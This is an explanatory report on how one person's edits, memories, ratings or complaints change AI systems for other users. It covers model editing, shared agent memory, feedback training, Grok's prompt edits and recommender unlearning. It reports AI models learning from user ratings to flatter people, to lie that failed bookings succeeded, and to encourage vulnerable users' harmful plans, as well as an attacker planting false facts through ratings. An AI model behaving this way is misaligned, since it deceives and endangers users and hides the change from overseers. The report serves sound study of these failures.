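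Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the method inserts facts as reliably as originally reported. But after 2,000 edits of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, its score on neighboring facts had fallen from 89 to 69. After 5,000 edits it was 49, about what guessing between the old and new answers would give. General ability declined later, with the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropping from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Another model, GPT-J, declined much less.

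The choice of protected text also affects how much an edit damages a model's other abilities. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit ruined a Qwen3 model's mathematics and programming scores when Wikipedia text supplied the key covariance. With a different collection of text, both scores stayed close to the unedited model's. Llama 3 was stable with either collection.

Several newer methods withstand more edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), earlier editors, including AlphaEdit, lost nearly all their general language ability within about 4,000 edits, while the new method avoided collapse through 20,877. *HiEdit* (2026) reports results comparable to the unedited model's on most general tasks after 10,000 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes three methods that remain largely stable up to 30,000. The papers report different failure points for AlphaEdit, probably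 because they use different models and settings.

These results are only partly reassuring for third parties, because the general tests cover skills such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model could keep those skills and still tell another user the wrong birthplace for someone. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiment, the score on neighboring facts fell by 20 points over the first 2,000 edits, while general ability hardly changed.

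### Correcting through search instead

Meng and colleagues designed ROME as a research tool, not for large-scale use. OpenAI may fine-tune a model to correct a falsehood, but it also relies on blocklists and web search. Its help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, lets people ask that inaccurate information about them stop appearing in responses. This commitment concerns outputs, so OpenAI can meet it without changing the model's weights.

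An experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports supplying the correct fact along with the question, as a web search can, instead of changing the weights. They compared the editing methods with stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On average, stating the fact scored more than 10 percentage points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and 29 points higher on LLaMA. The model could combine the stated fact with what it already knew, so more of the wanted consequences followed. Because the weights don't change, a fact supplied only for questions about the requester cannot affect the system's answers to other questions.

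However, Cohen and colleagues always put the right fact in the prompt, whereas a real system has to detect when it is needed. If someone asks ChatGPT who was convicted in the Note Printing Australia case, the question does not contain Hood's name. A search triggered only by his name would not start, and the model could still name him among those convicted.

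## A shared assistant that applies one colleague's preference to another

The memory of a shared assistant works much like a web search. The system looks up stored text and gives it to the model with each new request. This doesn't change the model's weights, as training on users' ratings would. But the text may come from another user, as when the assistant applied the analyst's definition of "last year" and gave her colleague a wrong patient count. Yang and colleagues call this failure unintentional cross-user contamination.

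### How a preference travels

After each exchange, the assistant writes a record of it to the shared store. When the next request arrives, the assistant reads the store and picks out what seems relevant. It then answers, using both the request and the retrieved text. If W, R and f stand for the write, read and answer steps, and x is the colleague's question, then

S⁺ = W(S, the analyst's exchange), and the colleague's answer = f(x, R(S⁺, x)).

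The paired run compares this answer with f(x, R(S, x)). The formula shows that a developer can change what the assistant stores, which records it retrieves for whom, or how the model treats a retrieved record.

The researchers tested two systems. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and was run on two databases of intensive-care patients, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each entry in its memory holds an earlier question, some background knowledge and the code that produced the answer. To answer a new question, EHRAgent uses the four most similar entries as examples. The second system simulates a workspace in the messaging service Slack, where an assistant posts messages and compiles reports. The assistant has access to the whole history of everyone's conversations with it.

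Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination. In semantic contamination, the assistant applies one user's meaning of a term to other users, such as taking "last year" to mean the past 12 months. Another user wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests, and this changed a colleague's list of the five most frequent tests.

Transformation contamination affects how the assistant processes or presents a result. For example, one user asks for a hospital cost rounded to the nearest dollar, and later users get rounded costs too. That may do little damage. But when another user wanted a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", a colleague who then asked how many visits a different patient had made got "nonzero" instead of 1.

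In procedural contamination, the assistant reuses a method from one user's task in another user's task. While counting messages in the Slack workspace for one user, it left out those with links, on the grounds that they were usually automated. When a colleague later asked it to rank everyone by total messages, it left out messages with links again and got the ranking wrong. In the researchers' script, the assistant had proposed this rule and the first user had only agreed to it. People can therefore change their colleagues' results just by approving how the assistant did their own task.

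### How often it went wrong

Yang and colleagues handwrote 34 such preferences, which they call source conventions: 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the assistant completed correctly without the convention. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

With the convention in shared state, the result changed in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked like any other answer, so a user would have had to check the database to notice. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong. MIMIC-III questions involve more tables, and code that the convention had altered was more likely to break.

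These rates are better read as the chance of failure once an unsuitable record has reached the model, and they do not show how often shared assistants fail in ordinary use. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors, and they wrote follow-up questions that closely resembled the original ones. In the hospital tests, the store held only five records and EHRAgent retrieved four of them, so choosing at random would have included the colleague's record 80% of the time.

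The Slack figure also includes some fairly harmless changes, because a model judged the Slack cases only on whether the assistant had followed the earlier convention. Some of these conventions were worded as rules for everyone. For example, one begins with "In our workspace" and reserves a channel for official announcements. An assistant that applies this rule to a colleague is doing what the first user said, and its mistake, if any, is letting one person set policy for the team.

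### Cleaning notes before storing them

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by having GPT-4o rewrite each exchange before the assistant stores it. The rewrite keeps the task and the facts but removes personal definitions, formats and working methods. If GPT-4o cannot safely separate the two, the assistant stores nothing from that exchange. The table gives the contamination rate before and after this rewriting.

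| Type of contamination | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83% → 0% | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
| Transformation | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
| Procedural | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |
| All | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |

Most of the figures for a single type are based on only three or four conventions, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between Slack and the hospital databases is much clearer. In Slack, a convention exists only as words in a conversation, and deleting the words removes it. For the hospital databases, EHRAgent also stores code, which can still contain the convention after the cleaning step has removed it from the question.

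For example, one user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed between two measurements and said they wanted only the size of the change. EHRAgent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step deleted the user's remark about size but kept the code. A colleague who asked the same question without that remark got 26, when the right answer was −1. The right answer for the first user would have been 1, so the memory had carried over a programming error as well as a preference.

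A better cleaning tool could find and delete a rounding rule, which is usually in one identifiable piece of code, but a counting method can shape the whole program, so there may be no single line to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest having the assistant write new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code. They did not test this, and it would lose some of the benefit of having a memory.

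### What users gain from sharing

Giving every user a separate memory would prevent contamination, but each user would have to teach the assistant things it had already learned from others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system meant to avoid this by sharing experience of how to do a task while keeping each user's preferences separate.

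When a user's task succeeds, a model turns it into a general procedure and replaces personal details with blanks. A procedure for ordering drinks might include checking the customer's preferred temperature without recording what anyone prefers. The system first combines the new procedure with the user's earlier ones, then uses the resulting changes to update a pool that all users share. For a new task, the assistant retrieves up to five procedures from the user's own collection and the shared pool. It fills in the blanks using only the current user's preferences.

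Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with the same system restricted to each user's own experience, using four models. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps on recorded web pages by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, average success in simulated orders and travel bookings by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and scores on coding tasks by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The user's own preferences had a much larger effect than sharing. One Qwen model completed 7% of the orders and bookings without memory, 27% with the user's preferences, and 29% with ShareMem.

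People who are new to a task gain the most from sharing. When users had no experience of their own with a website, the shared pool added 4.1 points. The gain fell to 1.3 points when their own experience covered half of the tasks, and disappeared when it covered nearly all of them. The benefit also depends on the quality of the shared material. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes, ShareMem got 40.7% of steps right, compared with 40.4% for separate memories.

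### Private facts in a shared memory

Besides spreading unsuitable habits, a shared memory can hold facts that a colleague should never see. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 fictitious workplace scenarios to measure this. They labeled each fact by whether the task requires it and by which users may know it. In one scenario, an employee, Eli, cannot attend a meeting on Tuesday at 10 because of cancer treatment. Whoever schedules the meeting needs to know that Eli is unavailable then, but not why.

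The researchers tested eight models in three system designs, with firm instructions to protect privacy. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and design. Not every failure was a leak, because a run also failed if the system missed a fact it needed. A design in which one agent served all the users failed every time by definition, because that agent had access to all the facts.

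One experiment compared types of memory in a system where each user had an agent and a coordinator passed messages between the agents. The system ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Without memory, 11.0% of the facts that the system should have hidden from someone became available to the wrong user's agent. The figure was 10.1% when each agent had a private memory and 34.8% when all of them shared one. But with shared memory, the agents also found 66% of the facts they needed instead of 59%, and sent fewer than half as many messages.

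Gupta and colleagues count a fact as exposed if the wrong agent could read it in any of three runs, even if no person saw it. Their exposure rates therefore measure the opportunity for harm.

Removing private details helped much more than labeling them as private. In a task-assignment test with a single agent, 18.0% of inappropriate facts leaked. Warning the model that a detail was sensitive lowered the rate to 16.5%, while removing the detail lowered it to 4.9%. But someone has to know in advance which details to remove, and the models were often bad at judging this.

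### Choosing who can read a memory

A developer can combine shared memory with separate memories for each user. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a system that gives every stored lesson one of four audiences: one user with one assistant, one user with any assistant, everyone who uses a particular assistant, or everyone. It sends private and reusable material to separate writers, and the writer that sees private material can store it only in that user's own memory.

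Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA with five fictitious users and seven assistants, mostly on programming and spreadsheet tasks. The users stated their preferences for documents, such as the date format, only in the first of three rounds. In the later rounds, the researchers checked how well the assistants did their tasks and whether they still followed those preferences.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, compared with no memory | Preferences followed |
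|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| Separate for each user and assistant | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| Four audiences, with regular review | 16.3 points | 89% |

The store shared by everyone excluded private material, so it carried over no preferences. When Wang and colleagues allowed private material, the assistants still followed only 15% of the preferences. With four audiences and regular review, the system rarely put anything in the wrong place. In 3.6% of checks, a user's preference appeared in someone else's memory.

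None of the four audiences is a team. Suppose a hospital's billing staff use "last year" to mean the past 12 months, while everyone else means the calendar year. MIXUA can store the definition only for one person or for everyone, so it reaches either too few people or too many. *AIM* (2026), another memory system, has two levels, private for a user's preferences and public for shared entries, and it records who created the shared ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines scope more broadly, as the users, groups, tasks, tools and times for which a stored item is valid. It surveys 435 works and finds that researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to controlling their use.

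### Owner labels

A developer can add the owner's name to a record, rather than restrict who can read it, and rely on the model to take the name into account. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using saved logins in a simulated set of apps. They replaced a user's login for one app with another person's, then asked the assistant to do a task in that app. Across seven models, the assistant used the wrong person's account in 92 of 305 runs when its notes on earlier sessions named no one. When each note named the owner in the same sentence as the login, it did so once.

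Labels in other positions worked less reliably. In a plain list of logins, a name at the end of the line cut Grok 4.7's misuse from 28 of 35 runs to none, but Claude Sonnet 5's only from 31 to 28. When a label in the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, two models used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. The system should therefore take the owner's name from the session in which the user logged in, rather than let a model guess it.

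Outside this deliberately difficult test, models that saw another user's login seldom misused it. In one shared store of 763 logins, the five notes retrieved from the store included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. A DeepSeek model acted on such a login in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another. The exposure rates in PiSAs may similarly overstate how often a colleague is harmed. But So and colleagues found that only separating the store by user removed the exposure.

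Labels may protect less well against the misuse of preferences. In one version of their system, Hu and colleagues let the assistant see other users' preferences, labeled each preference with its source, and told it not to let them override the current user's. One model still ordered hot milk tea for a customer whose own record specified extra ice, and it described the choice as that customer's earlier preference. Another booked a business-class flight to Seoul for a user who needed economy.

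The researchers confirmed this kind of misuse in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which the model had seen other people's preferences, and in 10.7% for one model on the coding tasks. They used a model to find the cases and did not measure how many it missed. A label was not enough, perhaps because another customer's taste can look like useful evidence, whereas a login plainly belongs to one person. Sharing the preferences had little benefit, since average scores were lower than ShareMem's for all four models.

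### Asking before reuse

An owner label would show that the analyst's definition came from her, but not whether her colleagues use it too. The assistant could ask her when it stores the definition, but the wording of the question matters. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) gives the example of someone who buys a desk for a temporary workspace. The assistant proposes to use this purchase when it suggests a matching shelf, but not to conclude that the buyer generally likes pale wood. The buyer can approve both without saying whether the desk should influence suggestions for a new home. A question about a different task would settle that. Similarly, the assistant would need to ask the analyst about a colleague's count, not about her own next one.

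But the analyst may not know what her colleague means, so the assistant may have to ask the colleague. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) proposes rules for when to ask. Under these rules, the assistant should not keep an instruction that the user limited to one occasion. It should ask if the scope is unclear and a mistake would matter, or if it knows a preference only second-hand. The full set of rules has not yet been tested.

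Participants in *MemoSync* (2026), a study of memory in coding assistants, wanted fewer confirmations of simple instructions and explicit preferences. One felt that when they stated a preference for a certain style of variable names, the assistant should simply save it to their personal memory. That seems reasonable, because a preference stored only for its owner doesn't affect anyone else. The assistant could save such preferences without asking, and ask only before applying one to another person.

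It could also check whether the answer depends on the preference. In the patient example, the two definitions give different counts, so the assistant should ask the colleague which one they mean, or at least state the definition in its answer. If both definitions gave the same count, it would not need to ask.

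## Feedback and complaints that change a chatbot for everyone

A preference stored in a shared memory affects only people whose questions retrieve it. If a provider builds a preference into the chatbot's default behavior, it affects everyone who uses the product. That preference may come from many users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings supply data for the next round of training, or from one person who owns the company or has its attention.

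### How a rating changes the weights

A thumbs-up is a change request only in a loose sense. People may click it because an answer is correct, short or flattering, and the click doesn't record the reason. Probably few of them mean to change the answers other people get.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains on such judgments. The model writes responses to a prompt, and several "reward signals" score them on qualities such as correctness, safety or how much users like them. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

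Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method popular with researchers, works directly from the clicks. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the error that it tries to reduce as

error = 1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), where r = log(p_new / p_old).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The model gave the rated answer probability p_old before training and gives it p_new now. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how strongly the model may depart from its old behavior, and z measures how far its answers to that question have drifted overall.

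Suppose β is 1 and z is 0. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so r is 0 and the error is 0.5. Doubling the probability of the answer after a thumbs-up would cut the error to 0.33, as would halving it after a thumbs-down. Training then shifts the weights to lower this error, as with any other examples.

The formula has no term for the person who clicked. All users share the same weights, so an answer that one person liked becomes more likely for the next person who asks the same question, and often for people who ask similar ones. The rater's identity can matter only if the conversation contains clues to it.

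### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

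The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions to the model that the provider places before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more likely.

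Testing should have caught this. OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But one of the measures in such a test is thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the update had trained the model to get that same kind of approval, so the model would tend to do well on the test.

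Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favorable metrics and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

There is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since the behavior came with the new version and OpenAI responded by restoring the old one. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account a few days later, OpenAI listed several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account includes the comparison that would settle the question, a model trained with everything except the new reward signal.

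Anyone who used the new version could get the flattery, whether or not they had rated an answer. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some of them liked the change, but that doesn't mean it was good for them. A man who is furious with his brother may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes his side, then later regret the message it encouraged him to send.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavior problems block a launch even when a model's metrics are good. It also planned to offer several default personalities, because a single default could not suit everyone. A user who wants a warmer chatbot could then choose one without making it warmer for others.

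### Ratings from a vulnerable minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether a few unusual raters can do much harm when the vast majority are sensible. They started with a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on the simulated ratings using KTO.

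At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to report a successful booking or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them to give in, which it soon learned to do.

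The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Most users rated sound advice highly, while a minority rated encouragement highly. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from what they had written about themselves and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice. KTO rewards this behavior because it pleases both groups, which treating everyone alike could not do.

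Sensible feedback from the majority therefore didn't outweigh the minority's, and it made the problem harder to detect. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A company that checked average behavior would have found nothing wrong, although 2% of a service with 500 million users is 10 million people.

At least in the simulation, the people most at risk had given bad ratings themselves. But the model learned to respond to a kind of person, so someone who has never rated an answer and badly wants to stay sober could get the same encouragement if she describes herself as the vulnerable users did.

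Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

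No real people took part, and the 2% result comes only from the therapy setting. The vulnerable users' self-descriptions also hinted fairly plainly that they were easily led, although Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints. The harmful behavior also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights. The study shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

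### Ratings from one determined user

A single person can also deliberately use ratings to change what a model tells everyone. Hilel and colleagues found that one user could do this just by writing prompts and rating the answers, with no special access to the system. They tested Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, by planting claims about an invented animal called a "wag". The model preferred the planted answer on 5% of multiple-choice questions about the animal before training, and on 65% after training on data in which a tenth of the examples came from the manipulative user. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a routine check would not have revealed the change.

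Manipulative ratings also affected the model's answers on real-world topics. With 10,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, the model preferred false financial headlines on 32% of questions. Adding 1,000 manipulative ratings raised this to 73%. The 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also occurs with a second training method, so it isn't specific to KTO.

A multiple-choice question shows which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, but most people don't ask chatbots questions that way. When the model answered in its own words, the planted claims appeared far less often. The rates were 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the financial news, according to a poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues.

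Large providers also collect many more ratings than these experiments used. The poster argues that the number of manipulative ratings matters more than their share of the total. But even in the experiment with 10,000 ordinary ratings, about one rating in eleven was manipulative, so the results can't show what a few hundred manipulative ratings would do among millions. Providers may also filter suspicious ratings, as Hilel and colleagues acknowledge. For other users, the main finding is that ratings can change what a model presents as fact as well as its tone. A user who later asks about the subject can't tell that someone else's ratings affected the answer.

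### Grok's instructions in 2025

The pressure to change Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came mainly from Musk himself. Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so users could see its political answers and complain to him directly. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that prominent right-wing figures had called Grok too liberal and that Musk agreed.

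Most of the known changes were edits to Grok's system prompt. Such an edit takes effect at once, needs no training and reaches every user of that version of the product. It is just as easy to undo, whereas OpenAI had to restore an entire earlier model to remove the flattery from GPT-4o.

In June 2025, an X user criticized Grok for saying that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's published instructions so that it would "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

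Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. On July 11, it told Grok to be more independent and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

### What The New York Times measured

To find out what these edits did, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May, so the reporters could use the API to ask the same questions under instructions from different dates. This method is close to the paired run described earlier, with the system prompt as the variable.

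FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by July 11, updates to Grok had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the instructions of May 16, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With those of July 6, it answered that the data pointed to the left as more violent. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, according to The Decoder, and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that the instructions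 caused much of the slant, though resembling other chatbots doesn't prove that an answer is neutral, because they may share a bias.

The leftward movement on social issues is harder to explain as something Musk wanted. A short general instruction can affect answers its writer never considered, much as editing one fact in a model can disturb others.

### Whose wishes changed Grok?

The published prompts show what xAI changed, and the newspaper's test shows that such changes affect the answers. The evidence that a particular complaint led to a particular edit is weaker. Musk's complaint likely mattered, because he promised a fix and xAI then changed the instructions in the direction he wanted. But the prompts don't record who asked for an edit or why. When users accused Grok of a renewed tilt to the right that July, Fortune (2025) pointed to the new instructions and recalled Musk's earlier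 criticism. Its account shows that the criticism came before the new instructions, but not that it caused them.

In another often-cited example, the only evidence is the order of events. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning. New England Public Media (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, a well-known concern of Musk's. The timing and his announcement suggest that he caused the change, but chatbots vary their answers, so the two answers could also differ by chance.

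xAI blamed two other changes on staff who had acted without approval. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the edit without permission, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. The company said that somebody had changed the prompt in violation of its policies, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, and this was when it started to publish its prompts. If these explanations are true, a single employee could change what Grok told everybody, with no complaint from Musk at all.

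Musk's opinions could even reach users without anyone adding them to the prompt. In July 2025, people noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports that xAI also wrote in a prompt comment that following its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted, and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

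Different people requested the changes in these cases, but other users were in much the same position. Someone who asked Grok about political violence in both May and July could get two different answers even though there was no new evidence, with no notice in the conversation that the instructions had changed.

### From a false statement to a role in policy

In April 2025, Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot, Meta AI, had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI.

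The settlement gave Starbuck a say in how a chatbot deals with politics, which concerns everyone who asks it a political question. This went well beyond what Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, got, which was a filter on false statements about himself. The agreement gave no comparable role to people with other political views, or to those with the same complaint but no lawsuit.

Meta and Starbuck said in a joint statement that the company had made great progress on accuracy and political bias since they began talking. But Meta had its own reasons to improve on both, so the statement doesn't show that Starbuck's advice changed any answers.

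### Sorting corrections from preferences

A provider that wants to learn from its users could avoid some of these problems by deciding whether each comment should change the default. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that tries to do this using what users write after they receive an answer.

SLIFT first splits the user's message into separate points and compares each with the original task. A point that every fully valid answer would have to satisfy, such as correcting a factual error or keeping to a length limit, is a general correction. A point that fits the task but that a valid answer could do without, such as a wish for an analogy from the kitchen, is a conditional preference. SLIFT learns nothing from the rest, which includes unrelated requests, unclear remarks and reactions that ask for no change.

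The model then gets two adapters, small sets of extra weights that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter learns the general corrections, which become part of the default. The other learns from the preferences. Given the task and the default answer, it either leaves the answer alone or suggests a specific improvement, which the model uses to revise the answer once.

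Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and a Ministral model with 14 billion. In the first test, another model simulated the users and their feedback. The table gives average scores out of 100 on new tasks.

| Version | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on feedback | 49.17 | 49.81 |
| Corrections only, preferences discarded | 51.88 | 51.42 |
| Corrections and preferences both trained into the default | 52.28 | 51.05 |
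| SLIFT, with separate adapters | 55.85 | 53.22 |

For one model, training the preferences into everyone's default was hardly better than throwing them away, and for the other it was slightly worse. Keeping the preferences separate helped both models.

The researchers also trained on 15,000 conversations with real users. With this data, SLIFT raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction from 82.6% to 86.4% for Qwen and from 65.9% to 69.7% for Ministral. When they trained the second adapter only on cases that needed an improvement, with no examples of leaving an answer alone, the share fell to 72.2% and 57.6%, well below the untrained models. A system that applies learned preferences too freely can therefore perform worse than one that hasn't learned any.

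A separate model judged 97.0% of the simulated feedback fully usable, but only 50.4% of the real feedback. For Qwen, 19.4% of the points that SLIFT extracted from real messages were general corrections, 42.9% were preferences, and 37.7% contained nothing for the model to learn, so by this count about four out of five points gave no reason to change the default.

SLIFT's sorting is imperfect. When another model checked 500 points from real feedback that SLIFT had classed as general corrections, it classed 44 as preferences. If those labels are right, about 9% of the corrections SLIFT would build into the default are personal preferences.

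SLIFT also limits preferences by task rather than by person. All users share its second adapter, which has no information about who is asking. In one example, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard and for advice on sharing it with the team. The default answer covered both requests, but the second adapter suggested a shorter opening and bullet points for a busy manager, neither of which the user had mentioned. An automatic evaluator preferred the revised email, and many users would too. But someone who dislikes bullet points in emails would get them because of other people's feedback. Li and colleagues measured the quality of answers and did not test how one user's feedback affected another, so the size of this spillover is unknown.

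SLIFT would help little with the GPT-4o problem if users only gave feedback by clicking, because a thumbs-up contains no text to sort. It might do better with written comments. "Great answer, thanks" asks for no change, so SLIFT would learn nothing from it, and users who praised flattery would not cause more of it.

Political complaints are harder to sort because SLIFT's test depends on what counts as a valid answer. Starbuck's objection that he was not at the Capitol passes easily, since any answer that placed him there would be invalid. Musk also saw his demand that Grok trust the media less as a correction, but many of his critics would call it a preference. They disagree about what a valid answer is, and SLIFT leaves that decision to the model that does the sorting.

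## Removing one user's activity from a recommender system

Unlike a correction or a preference, a deletion request removes information from a system, and a recommender system may have been using that information to choose films for somebody else. Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people have liked. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*, trace this method to the assumption that similar users tend to favor the same items.

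Suppose Cara has not seen film X, but the two users whose ratings most resemble hers have. Ana gave it 5 and Ben gave it 2. The service predicts Cara's rating as their mean, 3.5, and shows her film Y instead, which it predicts at 4. Then Ben deletes his data. Only Ana's rating of X is left, so the prediction rises to 5 and the service shows Cara X instead of Y, even though nothing about Cara has changed.

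Many services use matrix factorization rather than averaging over neighbors. It gives every user and every film a short list of numbers, and predicts a user's rating of a film by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. If Cara's numbers are (1, 0.5) and film X's are (3, 1), the prediction is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Training fits the film's numbers to all its ratings, so retraining without Ben's rating might change them to (4, 2), which raises Cara's prediction to 5. Dan, whose numbers are (0.5, 1), has different tastes from Cara, but his prediction also rises, from 2.5 to 4.

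### One interaction deleted

Ben supplied half of the evidence about film X, but one record is a tiny share of a dataset with hundreds of thousands. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether removing one record still matters at that scale. It used four models and four datasets: songs people played, places they visited (from the app Foursquare), Wikipedia pages they edited and Reddit forums they posted in. The datasets had between 980 and 4,675 users and up to 1.3 million interactions, such as one play of one song.

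The researchers trained each model, then deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction in the training data and retrained the model. They kept the seed and the starting weights the same, so without the change the two models would have been identical. Altering one interaction changed the recommendation lists of all users.

To measure how much the lists changed, Oh and colleagues introduced rank list sensitivity, the average similarity between the lists before and after. Despite the name, a high value means that little changed. They calculated similarity in two ways. The Jaccard score divides the number of items on both lists by the number on either. If two top-10 lists share five films, they contain 15 different films between them, and the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes account of order:

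RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (share of items in common among the first d),

where the sum runs over every depth d in the list and p is usually 0.9. Differences near the top therefore count most.

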